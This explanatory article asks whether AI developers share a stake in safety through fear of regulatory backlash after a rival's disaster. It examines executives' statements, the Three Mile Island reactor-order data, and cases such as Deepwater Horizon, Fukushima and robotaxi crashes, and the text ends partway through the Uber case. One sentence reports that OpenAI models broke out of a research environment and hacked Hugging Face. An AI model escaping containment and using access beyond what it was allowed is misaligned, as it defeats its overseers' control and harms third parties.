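# Fear of Industry-Wide Regulatory Backlash as a Shared Stake for AI Developers

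## What do AI leaders say one company's disaster would do to the rest?

Fear of industry-wide regulatory backlash is the expectation that a serious accident or scandal at one company will anger or frighten the public and lead governments to impose new restrictions on every company in the same business. In artificial intelligence (AI), this concerns frontier developers, or labs, which train the most capable general-purpose models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. People who hold this view usually point to nuclear power, especially the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By the common account, American utilities stopped ordering reactors after that accident.

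If the view is right, competitors have a shared stake in safety. Each of them loses something when any one of them fails, however careful its own record. The full argument has four steps:

1. One frontier developer has an accident, or someone uses its model to do serious harm.
2. Governments respond by restricting all developers, including those that had no part in it. This is regulatory spillover.
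3. The companies see this coming before any accident happens.
4. Because they see it coming, they press one another to be careful, through criticism, inspection, joint rules, or the threat of exclusion or exposure.

Any of these steps could be wrong even if the others are right. Governments might punish only the company responsible. Companies might foresee restrictions on the whole industry but decide that lobbying costs less than policing a rival, or each might wait for the others to do the policing. The next sections test these steps against the history of nuclear power and other industries, and then against the conduct of AI developers.

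AI developers mostly handle safety company by company, under safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic has had one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023. Its October 2024 post, *The case for targeted regulation*, explained that safety and security measures tighten as a model crosses defined capability thresholds. Other labs had by then adopted similar plans "to varying degrees". The frameworks are voluntary, and Anthropic conceded that the public and lawmakers had no way to check whether any company followed its own. In late February 2026 Anthropic weakened its policy. The Economist reported the following week, in *Accelerate like hell* (2026), that the company now promised only not to be the first to sell potentially dangerous systems, since it saw no point in restraining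 itself alone. Even a strict framework covers only its author's models, so a careful company is still exposed to a rival's carelessness. The four-step argument starts from that exposure.

### Executives speaking for themselves

As of early December 2026, no chief executive or founder of a frontier developer appears to have publicly made the full claim in their own words. Several leaders have made part of it, and reporters and academics have attributed other parts to unnamed executives. The last part, that fear of common restrictions moves companies to press their rivals, is missing from almost all of these statements.

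Anthropic's October 2024 post came nearest to addressing this question. The company urged governments to act within eighteen months and warned that delay could bring "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation that hampers progress" and also fails to prevent the risks. "Knee-jerk" suggests that Anthropic had an accident in mind, but it never said what event would trigger such regulation or at whose company it would happen. It proposed early, simple legislation that would require developers to publish their frameworks and test results and give them incentives to make the frameworks good. It also said the whole industry should adopt such frameworks voluntarily, which is as close as the post comes to asking anything of rivals. Anthropic wrote that one of the worst things that could happen was for people to associate the rules that prevent catastrophes with "burdensome or illogical" ones.

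Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later gave a partly contrary account of the same period. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalled that laws written ahead of the risks in 2023 and 2024 stood a high chance of "creating pointless or low-value compliance requirements" while missing the real dangers, and that Anthropic had therefore settled on transparency rules. So the company has feared bad regulation from governments that move too early as well as too late. The two fears are compatible, since a light disclosure law can come first and heavier rules can follow once the risks take shape. Still, a company can attach a warning about bad regulation to almost any timetable, which is one reason to ask whether the warning is mainly a lobbying argument.

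By the time of that essay, Amodei was basing his case for regulation on the danger itself. "However, now the risks are clearly here," he wrote, and he asked for binding rules modeled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator of air travel. Outside testers would examine the largest models for four risks (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), and the government could block a release. He compared AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are all regulated industries, rather than to nuclear power, where the Three Mile Island accident led to a backlash against the whole industry.

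Other first-hand statements from 2026 are similar. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told the BBC in June that the industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal" (Islam and Hays, *We need to stop AI developing without humans, says Anthropic co-founder*). He wanted people to keep control of the systems. In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called racing ahead at all costs absurd "once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). On 30 November Amodei asked Congress to let the government temporarily halt the development of advanced systems, and announced that Anthropic would delay the first training stage of a new model by at least six weeks. Hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" because, according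 to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, even a perfectly aligned system might be too far beyond human understanding to control. Google DeepMind asked for strict limits the same day, according to VandeHei and Allen's Axios column *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026).

A company that asks for the government to have the power to halt its models cannot fear regulation as such, but it can fear rules that legislators write quickly and in anger, with little regard for which precautions work. Anthropic made this distinction in 2024 when it contrasted "surgical" regulation with knee-jerk regulation. If this is what companies fear, their shared stake is only the difference between the rules they would accept anyway and the rules they would get after a disaster. For a developer that already wants strict limits, that difference may be small.

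In July 2026 Sam Altman spoke against limits on open-source AI (models that anyone can download and run), saying that humanity had always come to regret it when it "sacrificed its freedom for the sake of security" (Politis, *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence*). OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Google had signed a letter to Washington opposing such limits. Altman plainly feared restrictions, but he did not tie them to an accident at another lab.

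One public dispute concerned whether a single company's statements, rather than a disaster, could turn the public against all AI companies. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei's warnings for the public's hostility to AI, which has fed opposition to data centers and which Baker feared was making business difficult for the whole field. Amodei replied on X that the hostility was "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and that no AI leader's warnings were its main cause. He thought the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised. Both men assumed that AI companies share a reputation. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, also reports an accusation by David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, that Anthropic stokes fear to win rules that only it can easily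 meet. Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to write proposals that burden frontier companies and spare smaller ones.

### What executives are said to fear in private

The best-known evidence that AI executives fear a nuclear-style disaster is one sentence in *Accelerate like hell*, a March 2026 report in The Economist. "In private, AI bosses fret about a 'Chernobyl moment'", it begins, before defining this as the technology playing a part in "some sort of deadly or ruinous disaster". The sentence does not identify the executives, say how many there are, or mention regulation. The article then turns to a dispute in which the US defence department had threatened to cut Anthropic off for insisting on limits to the military use of its models. If the government punishes caution, the magazine argued, "only the reckless will survive". That argument is about what makes a disaster more likely, and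 it leaves unclear whether the bosses fear deaths, lawsuits, lost customers or new laws.

Futurism, an online technology magazine, exaggerated The Economist's sentence the same month, presenting it as a fear among tech leaders that an AI Chernobyl was "no longer a question of if, but when". The Economist had reported no such certainty. A reader who meets the claim second-hand could easily think chief executives agree that disaster is coming and that restrictions will follow, but the original supports neither conclusion.

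In October 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for a political revolt after a major AI event. This is better evidence of foresight, but preparing for a backlash is different from pressing a rival to prevent one.

### The Hindenburg and Chernobyl comparisons

Outside commentators have been more willing to say that one disaster could ruin the whole field. In February 2026, Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, compared AI to the airship. The Hindenburg burst into flames as it prepared to land in New Jersey in 1937, and 36 people died. In The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026), Wooldridge called a similar moment for AI "very plausible". He blamed "unbearable" commercial pressure for pushing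 companies to release a promising technology before they had tested it properly.

Wooldridge's comparison includes the first step of the argument and a version of the second. He says the airship "was a dead technology from that point on" because the fire had destroyed the world's interest in it. In this account, the loss of customers and investors was enough to end the industry, without a new law. Airship builders could still have a shared stake, since they all lose if nobody will board an airship, but that loss is different from regulatory spillover and requires different evidence. His explanation of why the accident is likely also weakens the hopeful conclusion of the four steps. If competition is strong enough to make companies skimp on their own testing, a diffuse fear of losing the whole market has not been enough to stop them.

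The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had made the regulatory version of the case a year earlier. CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), a March commentary that also ran in the journal Just Security, argues that one big disaster, for instance in biotechnology or critical infrastructure, could make the public lose confidence in AI, slow the technology down and put the country behind its foreign rivals. It cites as precedents Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the Soviet reactor that exploded in 1986, and the fall in reactor building that followed each. This is the clearest statement of the first two steps by anyone outside the companies, but it is addressed to the government. The commentary urges Washington to anticipate major risks and to keep its AI Safety Institute, the federal body that tested advanced models, which the administration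 reportedly planned to dismantle. It is concerned with harm to the country and does not discuss competing companies policing one another.

Chernobyl and Three Mile Island also have different implications for AI, though commentators often mention them together. Three Mile Island was a partial meltdown with a far smaller toll than Chernobyl, so if it did halt reactor orders, an AI accident could have the same effect without killing many people. Chernobyl happened in another country, under another political system. If a foreign accident can bring restrictions at home, American labs have a stake in the conduct of Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, whose paper on its R1 model, according to *Accelerate like hell*, did not mention safety concerns when it first appeared. But American companies have few ways to inspect a Chinese rival or deny it anything it values.

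### Two claims that sound like this one

Many warnings from inside the labs concern the accident itself rather than the backlash. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote in September 2026 that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. The four-step argument does not cover extinction, because it requires an accident bad enough to enrage voters but small enough to leave a government that can legislate and an industry to restrict. Someone who believes what Hubinger believes has ample reason to press rival labs even if no legislature would ever act, so pressure between labs does not by itself show that they fear regulation.

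The other claim is that backlash is something to hope for. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, told NDTV at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026 that the leading chief executives privately admit the risk to humanity and wish they could stop. He said one of them saw such bleak prospects that he considered a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl the "best case", because it would push governments to regulate. Russell told the story again in Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, adding that the executive expects governments to stay out until such a disaster happens.

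Russell is the only source for the anecdote. He campaigns for regulation and has not named the man. The two tellings agree that one executive described a disaster on Chernobyl's scale as the best case. At least one later version, Madhyamam's *AI guru Stuart Russell warns of a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster without regulation*, attributes the view to "some executives". Russell is less consistent about who has spoken openly. He told NDTV that only Amodei had said in public that he wished he could stop, but in Noema he credits both Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, with saying that they would stop if everyone else did.

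If the story is accurate, the executive's incentives are the opposite of those in the four-step argument. In *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026), Russell says that each chief executive wants to "disarm" but cannot do so "unilaterally", because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its leader. A law that binds every company would free such an executive from the race, so he could benefit from a rival's accident that led to one. Fear of restriction would give him no reason to make the rival safer, though fear of the disaster itself might.

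Some advocates of regulation make a similar argument about smaller accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In remarks that Common Dreams published, Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called the incident "a quintessential warning shot" and asked what more evidence anyone needed that frontier models require meaningful regulation.

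## Did Three Mile Island end new reactor orders in the United States?

On 28 March 1979, a minor fault at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, became the worst accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power. A relief valve in Unit 2, one of the plant's two reactors, stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control room had no clear indicator of whether the valve was open or how much water still covered the core. The operators' training had not prepared them for such an event, and they misread the situation and made errors that uncovered the core. About half of it melted, though engineers learned this only years later, when they could examine the debris. The containment building held. According to Walker's *Three Mile Island* (2004), the plant released up to 13 million curies of radioactive noble gases, which do not bond with body tissue. It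 released less than 20 of the roughly 64 million curies of iodine-131 in the core, an isotope that can cause thyroid cancer. Federal experts estimated that no one off the site could have received as much as 100 millirems, a fifth of the annual limit for the public, and expected about one extra fatal cancer among everyone living within fifty miles.

Later health studies mostly agree with that estimate. A University of Pittsburgh team under Evelyn Talbott followed 32,135 people who had lived within five miles of the plant and, with data through 1998, found close to the expected number of cancers. But in 1997 Steve Wing and colleagues at the University of North Carolina reanalysed data from an earlier Columbia University study and concluded that radiation from the plant had increased leukemia and lung cancer, which the Columbia researchers denied. Walker, who accepts the majority view, was a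 historian at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator. The NRC sponsored his book but, he writes, placed no restrictions on it.

### Orders, cancellations and licences

A utility that wanted a reactor ordered one from a manufacturer, then needed a construction permit and finally an operating licence from the federal regulator. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* counts each of these steps.

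| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits | Full-power licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1966 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 1967 | 29 | 0 | 14 | 3 |
| 1968 | 16 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| 1969 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| 1970 | 14 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 14 | 15 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 | 15 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 | 2 |
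| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 4 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 | 4 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 4 |
| 1983 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 1984 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The boom of the late 1960s began with a price war. In 1963 General Electric offered to build a complete plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money, and its rival Westinghouse followed with similar offers. Walker puts their combined losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Utilities were then planning for electricity demand to grow by 7 percent or more a year, and nuclear plants, unlike coal plants, did not add to air pollution. Orders peaked at 42 in 1973. Early that year the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, projected nuclear capacity for the year 2000 that would have required more than 1,000 reactors.

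The reactor market fell sharply that autumn, when an oil embargo drove up fuel prices. Inflation made borrowing more expensive and a recession cut demand for power, leaving utilities with too many plants on order and too little money to build them. According to an official report quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, utilities deferred about half of all nuclear projects in the second half of 1974. From 1975 to 1978, the four years before the accident, they ordered 13 reactors and cancelled 37, a net loss of 24. (Walker counts 11 orders in those years.) In March 1978 Business Week wrote that the industry might "collapse altogether" within ten years. Utilities placed two more orders later that year and none from 1979 through 2003, the last year in the government's table.

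Utilities and government agencies ordered 259 reactors and cancelled 124. Of the other 135, 132 received full-power licences and three stood unfinished in 2003. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, as Koomey and Hultman (2011) note in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...* That includes all 41 orders from 1974 to 1978, so every surviving order was placed at least five years before the accident. However, some of those 41 cancellations came after March 1979, so the accident may have contributed to a few of them.

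### The case that the market had already collapsed

The best-known argument against blaming Three Mile Island comes from Nathan Hultman and Jonathan Koomey, who had compiled a database of American reactor costs. In *Three Mile Island*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hultman and Koomey (2013) reported that 40 percent of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 happened before the accident. The government's table gives a similar share, 53 of 124, or 43 percent. In *Was Three Mile Island the main driver of US nuclear power's decline?*, Koomey (2013) answered "no".

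Their evidence is mainly a matter of dates. An accident in 1979 cannot have caused a utility to drop a reactor in 1977, so something else was already driving cancellations. In their longer 2011 analysis Koomey and Hultman named what they thought it was:

- **Slower growth in demand.** Electricity use grew by about 7 percent a year from around 1960 until the early 1970s, and by about 3 percent from the late 1970s to the early 1990s.
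- **Spare capacity.** Utilities aim to have 15 to 20 percent more generating capacity than their customers use at the busiest moment. The national margin jumped to 27 percent in 1974 and 35 percent in 1975, and stayed between 30 and 41 percent through 1984.
- **Interest rates.** These peaked at around 20 percent between 1979 and 1981, which was ruinous for an industry that had to borrow for years before it could sell any power.
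- **Unfinished designs.** Builders started many reactors with as little as a tenth of the design complete, and scaled up plants before they had learned from smaller ones.
- **New competitors.** A 1978 law opened power generation to independent companies, which put the risk of cost overruns on investors where customers had carried it before.

Their list also includes the industry's loss of credibility, which they attribute partly to Three Mile Island and partly to earlier events such as a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant. They add that reactor costs and delays also grew in France, Germany and Britain, none of which had a similar accident.

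People in the nuclear field made the argument about demand at the time. Victor Gilinsky, one of the NRC's five commissioners, wrote in January 1980 that slowing and less predictable growth did not suit large projects that take many years to build. Scott Peters of the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, said utilities had found themselves "overcommitted" after the oil embargo.

The dates are good evidence that the decline began before the accident, but they do not show whether the 60 percent of cancellations that came later would have happened without it. The proposed causes also acted at different times. Slower demand and spare capacity were already hurting the market by 1974 and 1975. Interest rates peaked just as the consequences of the accident were arriving, so timing alone cannot show how much each contributed to a utility's decision to give up on a reactor in 1981. Generation by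 companies other than utilities was falling until 1979 and then rose more than fivefold by 1995, which helps explain why nobody ordered a reactor in the 1980s and 1990s but not the slump of 1974. Koomey and Hultman concede that nobody will probably ever know exactly how much blame the accident deserves, and they say that the effect of slower demand needs a state-by-state analysis that they had not done.

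Mark Cooper, an economist at Vermont Law School, agrees that the industry was in trouble early, but one of his findings weakens the argument from demand. During the 1970s and 1980s, utilities added more fossil-fuel capacity than the nuclear capacity they cancelled. Cooper (2012), in *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics, Fukushima Reignites the Never-Ending Debate*, concludes that utilities still needed new plants and that reactors lost to coal and gas on cost. He also calculates that by 1978 the industry had cancelled more reactor capacity than it had completed. Fewer reactors had been cancelled (53) than licensed (81), but the later designs were much larger than the early ones.

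### What the accident added

Some supporters of nuclear power blame the accident. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Double Symbolism of the Three Mile Island Restart* says the meltdown began America's turn away from nuclear energy, and that "a wave of new regulations" sent the cost of unfinished plants soaring and ended new construction for almost three decades. The institute campaigns for nuclear power and describes Koomey as an opponent of it, so neither side is disinterested. Its article infers cause from the order of events and leaves out the 53 reactors that utilities had cancelled by the end of 1978, before the accident. But the institute is right that the government changed the rules for every company.

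The first change was that the NRC suspended new construction permits and operating licences while it worked out what had gone wrong. In December 1979 President Carter supported the pause but asked the agency to end it within six months. He called nuclear power "an energy source of last resort" but said the country could not abandon it. A proposal to recommend a moratorium on construction permits had narrowly missed a majority on the presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny. The NRC issued no full-power licences in 1979 and two in 1980. It issued 13 construction permits in 1978 and two in 1979, and never issued another for any reactor on order at the time.

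The NRC then imposed permanent requirements. Plant owners had to install instruments that showed the water level in the core and the position of the relief valve. The NRC also set new rules on hydrogen control, radiation monitoring and plant supervision, made it harder to qualify as a senior operator, and expanded a programme that placed its inspectors full-time at every operating plant. These measures applied even to utilities that had never had a serious accident, a clear case of regulatory spillover. Walker writes that the measures added significantly to the cost of plants both in operation and under construction. The industry created its own inspection body, INPO, partly because executives wanted to limit how far the NRC would intrude into their management.

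Besides raising costs, one new rule gave state and local governments a way to block finished reactors. In August 1980 the NRC announced that it would license no new plant without a satisfactory plan for protecting people nearby in an emergency. Such plans depended on state and local governments, which could refuse to take part. Members of Congress foresaw this, but in July 1979 the Senate three times narrowly defeated proposals to let the federal government write the plan itself. State and local opposition later helped close one completed plant, Shoreham, which received its full-power licence in April 1989, shut down two months later and never restarted. Cooper thinks such cases were rare, and that cost was the usual reason for closing a reactor early.

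Public support fell as well. In New York Times–CBS polls, approval of building more nuclear plants fell from 69 percent in July 1977 to 46 percent on 5 April 1979, eight days after the accident. Approval of a plant in the respondent's own community fell from 55 to 38 percent. Harris, whose earlier poll was much closer to the accident, in October 1978, found a smaller drop, from 57 to 52 percent. A Gallup survey taken a few days later found 65 percent against closing the reactors that were already running. After Chernobyl in 1986, 78 percent opposed building more, but a majority still wanted to keep the existing ones.

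It is hard to explain the industry's decline with these polls. In 1977, when seven in ten Americans approved of building more reactors, utilities ordered four and cancelled ten. Public support had not been enough to sustain sales, so losing some of it cannot account for much of the fall in orders. The loss of support probably mattered politically, through the hearings, lawsuits and local refusals that made a half-built plant a riskier investment.

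Cooper has the most systematic evidence that the accident had an effect of its own. He collected data on 251 reactors, almost every one that American utilities had planned. He used regression to estimate how each of about two dozen variables was associated with whether a reactor was finished, how long it took and what it cost, holding the other variables constant. The variables included reactor size, the builder's experience, inflation, growth in demand, and the number of safety rules and fines. Stricter safety regulation was associated with a lower chance of completion, longer construction and higher costs. Reactors were also less likely to be completed in the period after Three Mile Island, even with the other variables held constant, and more likely where demand was growing faster.

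This supports both camps to a degree. An indicator for "after the accident" also picks up other changes around 1979 that Cooper's other variables measure poorly, such as investors' growing distrust of large projects. His measure of regulation has a similar problem. The NRC and its predecessor wrote and revised hundreds of safety rules during the 1970s, most of them before the accident, and reactor costs rose throughout, so the two would correlate even if the rules did not raise costs. Koomey and Hultman credit Cooper with a different suggestion, that the accident made the industry obey, and the NRC enforce, existing rules. If so, some of the cost that people attribute to Three Mile Island paid for safety measures that reactors should already have had.

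By a rough measure from the government's table, utilities were more likely to cancel unfinished reactors after the accident. Of the reactors on order but not yet licensed at the start of each year, they cancelled about 6 percent a year from 1974 to 1978 and about 11 percent a year from 1979 to 1984. The number cancelled rose only from 9.2 to 10 a year because fewer reactors were left to cancel. It is uncertain how much of the increase in risk the accident caused, since interest rates near 20 percent affected the same projects in the same years.

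The reasons given at the time for particular cancellations were just as mixed. Power Magazine's list of abandoned reactors attributes one cancellation to the accident and to doubts about whether the NRC would grant a licence or impose expensive rules. Union Electric gave up its second Callaway unit in 1981 because of the financial risk to investors. That year, Public Service Electric & Gas of New Jersey also dropped its second reactor at Hope Creek, which was about 19 percent complete. The first was then on course to cost $3.79 billion, while the original estimate for both had been $600 million.

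The number of working reactors in the United States kept growing after the accident, although some economists hold that the accident stopped the growth of the American fleet. Reactors licensed to operate rose from 70 at the end of 1978 to 112 at the end of 1990, and their total capacity nearly doubled. If the economists mean orders, growth had ended years before the accident. They also hold that the accident stifled nuclear research. This is more plausible, but manufacturers had sold almost nothing since 1974, and companies without sales have little reason to develop new designs. A fall in invention after 1979 would therefore be weak evidence that the accident stifled research, unless it was much steeper than the fall in orders could explain.

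### New orders, unfinished plants and working reactors

People who say that Three Mile Island killed nuclear power are usually running together three groups of reactors, which fared very differently.

New orders had already fallen to about three a year before the accident, so it had few left to stop, though it may have prevented a recovery. Walker thinks orders were "inconceivable" afterwards, and one industry leader said that no utility executive would consider ordering a reactor "unless he wanted to be certified or committed". But that remark came after years of overruns, in a country with more generating capacity than it needed. Even the industry's trade body, the World Nuclear Association, calls the accident a "major setback" in *Nuclear Power in the USA* but blames the long absence of new construction largely on cheaper gas and on the delays of the 1970s and 1980s.

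The accident mainly hurt companies that had reactors on order or under construction. At the end of 1978, utilities had 125 such reactors. They later cancelled 71, and 51 received full-power licences, the last in 1996. The pause and the new rules came when the owners had already borrowed heavily and changes were hard to make. Koomey and Hultman found that the shortest construction times stayed around five years for reactors begun between 1966 and 1972, then rose sharply for those begun in 1973 and 1974. They suspect that these later plants were far enough along by 1979 for new regulations to disrupt them, while builders could more easily adapt plants begun after 1974. They call this suggestive, and it fits the other evidence, but the same plants were also the most exposed to high interest rates.

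Reactors that were already running mostly kept running. Output from the American fleet fell by 9 percent between 1978 and 1980 but had passed its 1978 level by 1982. Only two reactors closed permanently between 1979 and 1986: Shippingport, an early plant that had reached retirement, and the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island. By 1990 the fleet was producing twice as much electricity as in 1978.

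Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor, Unit 1, was already shut down for refuelling when the accident happened. The NRC did not authorise its restart until May 1985, after more than six years of hearings, lawsuits and disputes over the owner's honesty, and federal court injunctions then kept it closed until October. Shift supervisors had cheated on licensing exams, and the operating company pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over false leak tests at Unit 2 before the accident. Other utilities paid for new equipment, training and delays, while the company responsible lost one reactor permanently and the use of the other for six and a half years.

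Three Mile Island did not end the growth of the US nuclear industry, because reactor orders had already collapsed by 1975. But one company's accident did bring a licensing pause and expensive new rules for all its competitors, weaken public support, and make it harder to finish plants that were already in financial trouble. The comparison gives AI developers reason to expect delays and extra costs after a rival's disaster, especially for projects already under way. It gives them much less reason to expect that a disaster would end demand for a product customers still want to buy.

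## When has one company's accident restricted a whole industry?

Unlike Three Mile Island, some accidents have cost little to anyone except the company responsible. The six below ended in different ways.

| Accident | Harm | Who lost permission or business | How | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindenburg airship, 6 May 1937 | 36 deaths | The only company flying passengers across oceans by airship | End of its passenger service | Permanently |
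| BP's Deepwater Horizon oil rig, 20 April 2010 | 11 deaths; a leak of 12 weeks | BP and at least 19 other operators | Halt to new deepwater drilling | 28 May to 12 October 2010, with a three-week gap; first new permit in February 2011 |
| Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, Japan, 11 March 2011 | Three meltdowns; over 150,000 evacuees | Every reactor owner in Japan, and some abroad | No restart after routine inspections | Several years for most reactors |
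| Uber self-driving car, Arizona, 18 March 2018 | 1 death | Uber; two start-ups in Boston | State ban on Uber; city request to the start-ups | Uber never returned to Arizona; brief pause in Boston |
| Cruise robotaxi, San Francisco, 2 October 2023 | 1 serious injury | Cruise | Loss of driverless permits | No set end |
| Baidu robotaxis, Wuhan, March 2026 | About 100 stalled cars, some with passengers | Reportedly, all robotaxi companies in China | No new licences | No end date reported |

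### Deepwater drilling after BP's spill

On 28 May 2010, while oil was still flowing from BP's well in the Gulf of Mexico, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended new deepwater drilling for six months. His order also stopped work on 33 wells that already had permits, including some operated by BP's competitors. It exempted the relief wells that BP was drilling to stop the leak.

Companies that supplied the rigs with boats and repairs sued. On 22 June, in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2010), Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the moratorium. He found that the government's safety report contained no analysis of any danger from the 33 wells the moratorium had stopped, and most of the rigs had passed inspection since the explosion. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" he asked. Eight of the experts who had reviewed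 the report said they did not support the blanket ban, which officials had added after the final review. The draft they saw had proposed a pause only for exploratory wells in more than 1,000 feet of water, but the order set the limit at 500 feet.

Salazar tried again on 12 July with a second order, which the Department of the Interior announced in *Secretary Salazar Issues New Suspensions to Guide Safe Pause on Deepwater Drilling* (2010). It relied on "the industry's inability in the deepwater to contain a catastrophic blowout". This was a better argument for stopping every company, because if no company could contain a leak at that depth, a clean record did not make a company's next well safe enough. BP's spill was also tying up the equipment that a second spill would need.

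Salazar lifted the suspension on 12 October, seven weeks early. According to the Department of the Interior's *Salazar* (2010), each operator's chief executive now had to certify compliance with the new rules, and each operator had to show that it could get containment equipment quickly. BP's rivals waited longer than the official suspension lasted. Noble Energy had started a well four days before BP's rig exploded and had to stop on 12 June. BOEMRE (2011), the offshore drilling regulator, let it resume eight and a half months later, on 28 February, after Noble had contracted for a device that could cap a leaking well. This was the first deepwater permit since the explosion.

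The moratorium was limited, and shallow-water drilling could continue under new rules. The government's lawyers pointed out in their brief in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al* that the moratorium did not affect existing production in the Gulf, which supplied 31 percent of the country's domestic oil.

### Japan's reactors after Fukushima

Fukushima had the most severe consequences for other companies of any accident in the table. After an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling at a Tokyo Electric Power plant, Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) treats Fukushima and Three Mile Island as the main evidence that an accident can damage a whole industry, and uses them to argue that AI developers should have to buy insurance. Trout works for a company that insures AI.

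Japan's nuclear plants closed gradually rather than by a single order. In May 2011 Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked another utility, Chubu Electric, to stop its reactors at Hamaoka, on an earthquake-prone coast. Chubu agreed, though he had no legal power to compel it. Other reactors shut down for the routine inspection that Japanese law requires about every thirteen months, and their owners could not get the political consent they needed to restart them. By May 2012 none was running. Two restarted that summer and ran until September 2013, after which none ran until August 2015. Meanwhile the government replaced its discredited nuclear regulator with a new one, which wrote stricter rules and checked reactors against them one at a time.

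The Fukushima accident affected other countries very differently. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and the last three in 2023, but it had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power and had postponed the closing dates only months before the accident. Switzerland decided not to replace its plants. American regulators ordered plants to add emergency equipment but did not close the fleet. Charles Ebinger, an energy specialist and self-described nuclear advocate, wrote in Brookings' *Three Strikes and Out?* that the accident had changed little about the prospects for new reactors in the United States, where he had already expected only four or five in the next 10 to 15 years. Reactors in all these countries had some of the same weaknesses, so much of the difference must have come from politics and from the conditions each industry already faced.

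### The Hindenburg had no competitors to restrict

The Hindenburg disaster marked the end of passenger airships, but it is a poor example of regulatory spillover because its German operator had no careful competitors left to suffer for its mistake. By 1937 that company was the only one carrying passengers across oceans by airship. Britain had given up after its R101 crashed in 1930, killing 48 people, and the US Navy had lost two large airships, the Akron in 1933 and the Macon in 1935. After the Hindenburg burned, the German company's other passenger ship, the Graf Zeppelin, made no more commercial flights.

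New restrictions did not end the airship business either. The Hindenburg flew on flammable hydrogen because the United States controlled nearly all the world's helium and restricted its export. After the fire, Congress made exports easier. But in 1938, after Germany annexed Austria, Interior Secretary Harold Ickes refused to release helium to Germany because he feared military use. A new German airship flew on hydrogen that year but never carried paying passengers.

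When the Hindenburg burned in May 1937, no airline was selling tickets across the North Atlantic, the airship's best route. But Pan American had begun carrying passengers across the Pacific the previous autumn, and in June 1939 it opened an Atlantic service with flying boats about twice as fast as the Hindenburg. The fire ended an airship service that would probably have lost its customers within a few years anyway. Three Mile Island similarly hurt an industry whose orders had already dried up.

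### Robotaxis: Uber, Cruise and Baidu

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Video showed the car's safety driver looking down. Governor Doug Ducey called the crash an "unquestionable failure" and barred Uber from testing in the state, Colorado Public Radio reported in *Arizona Suspends Uber's Self-Driving Vehicle Testing After Fatal Crash* (2018). Smith and Richardson (2018), in *Uber self-driving cars suspended from Arizona roads; Waymo moves ahead*, reported that his order did not affect other companies. Within hours Waymo, Google's sister company, announced it would open a ride-hailing service in Phoenix by the end of the year. Its chief executive, John Krafcik, said Waymo's technology would have detected Herzberg and avoided the crash.

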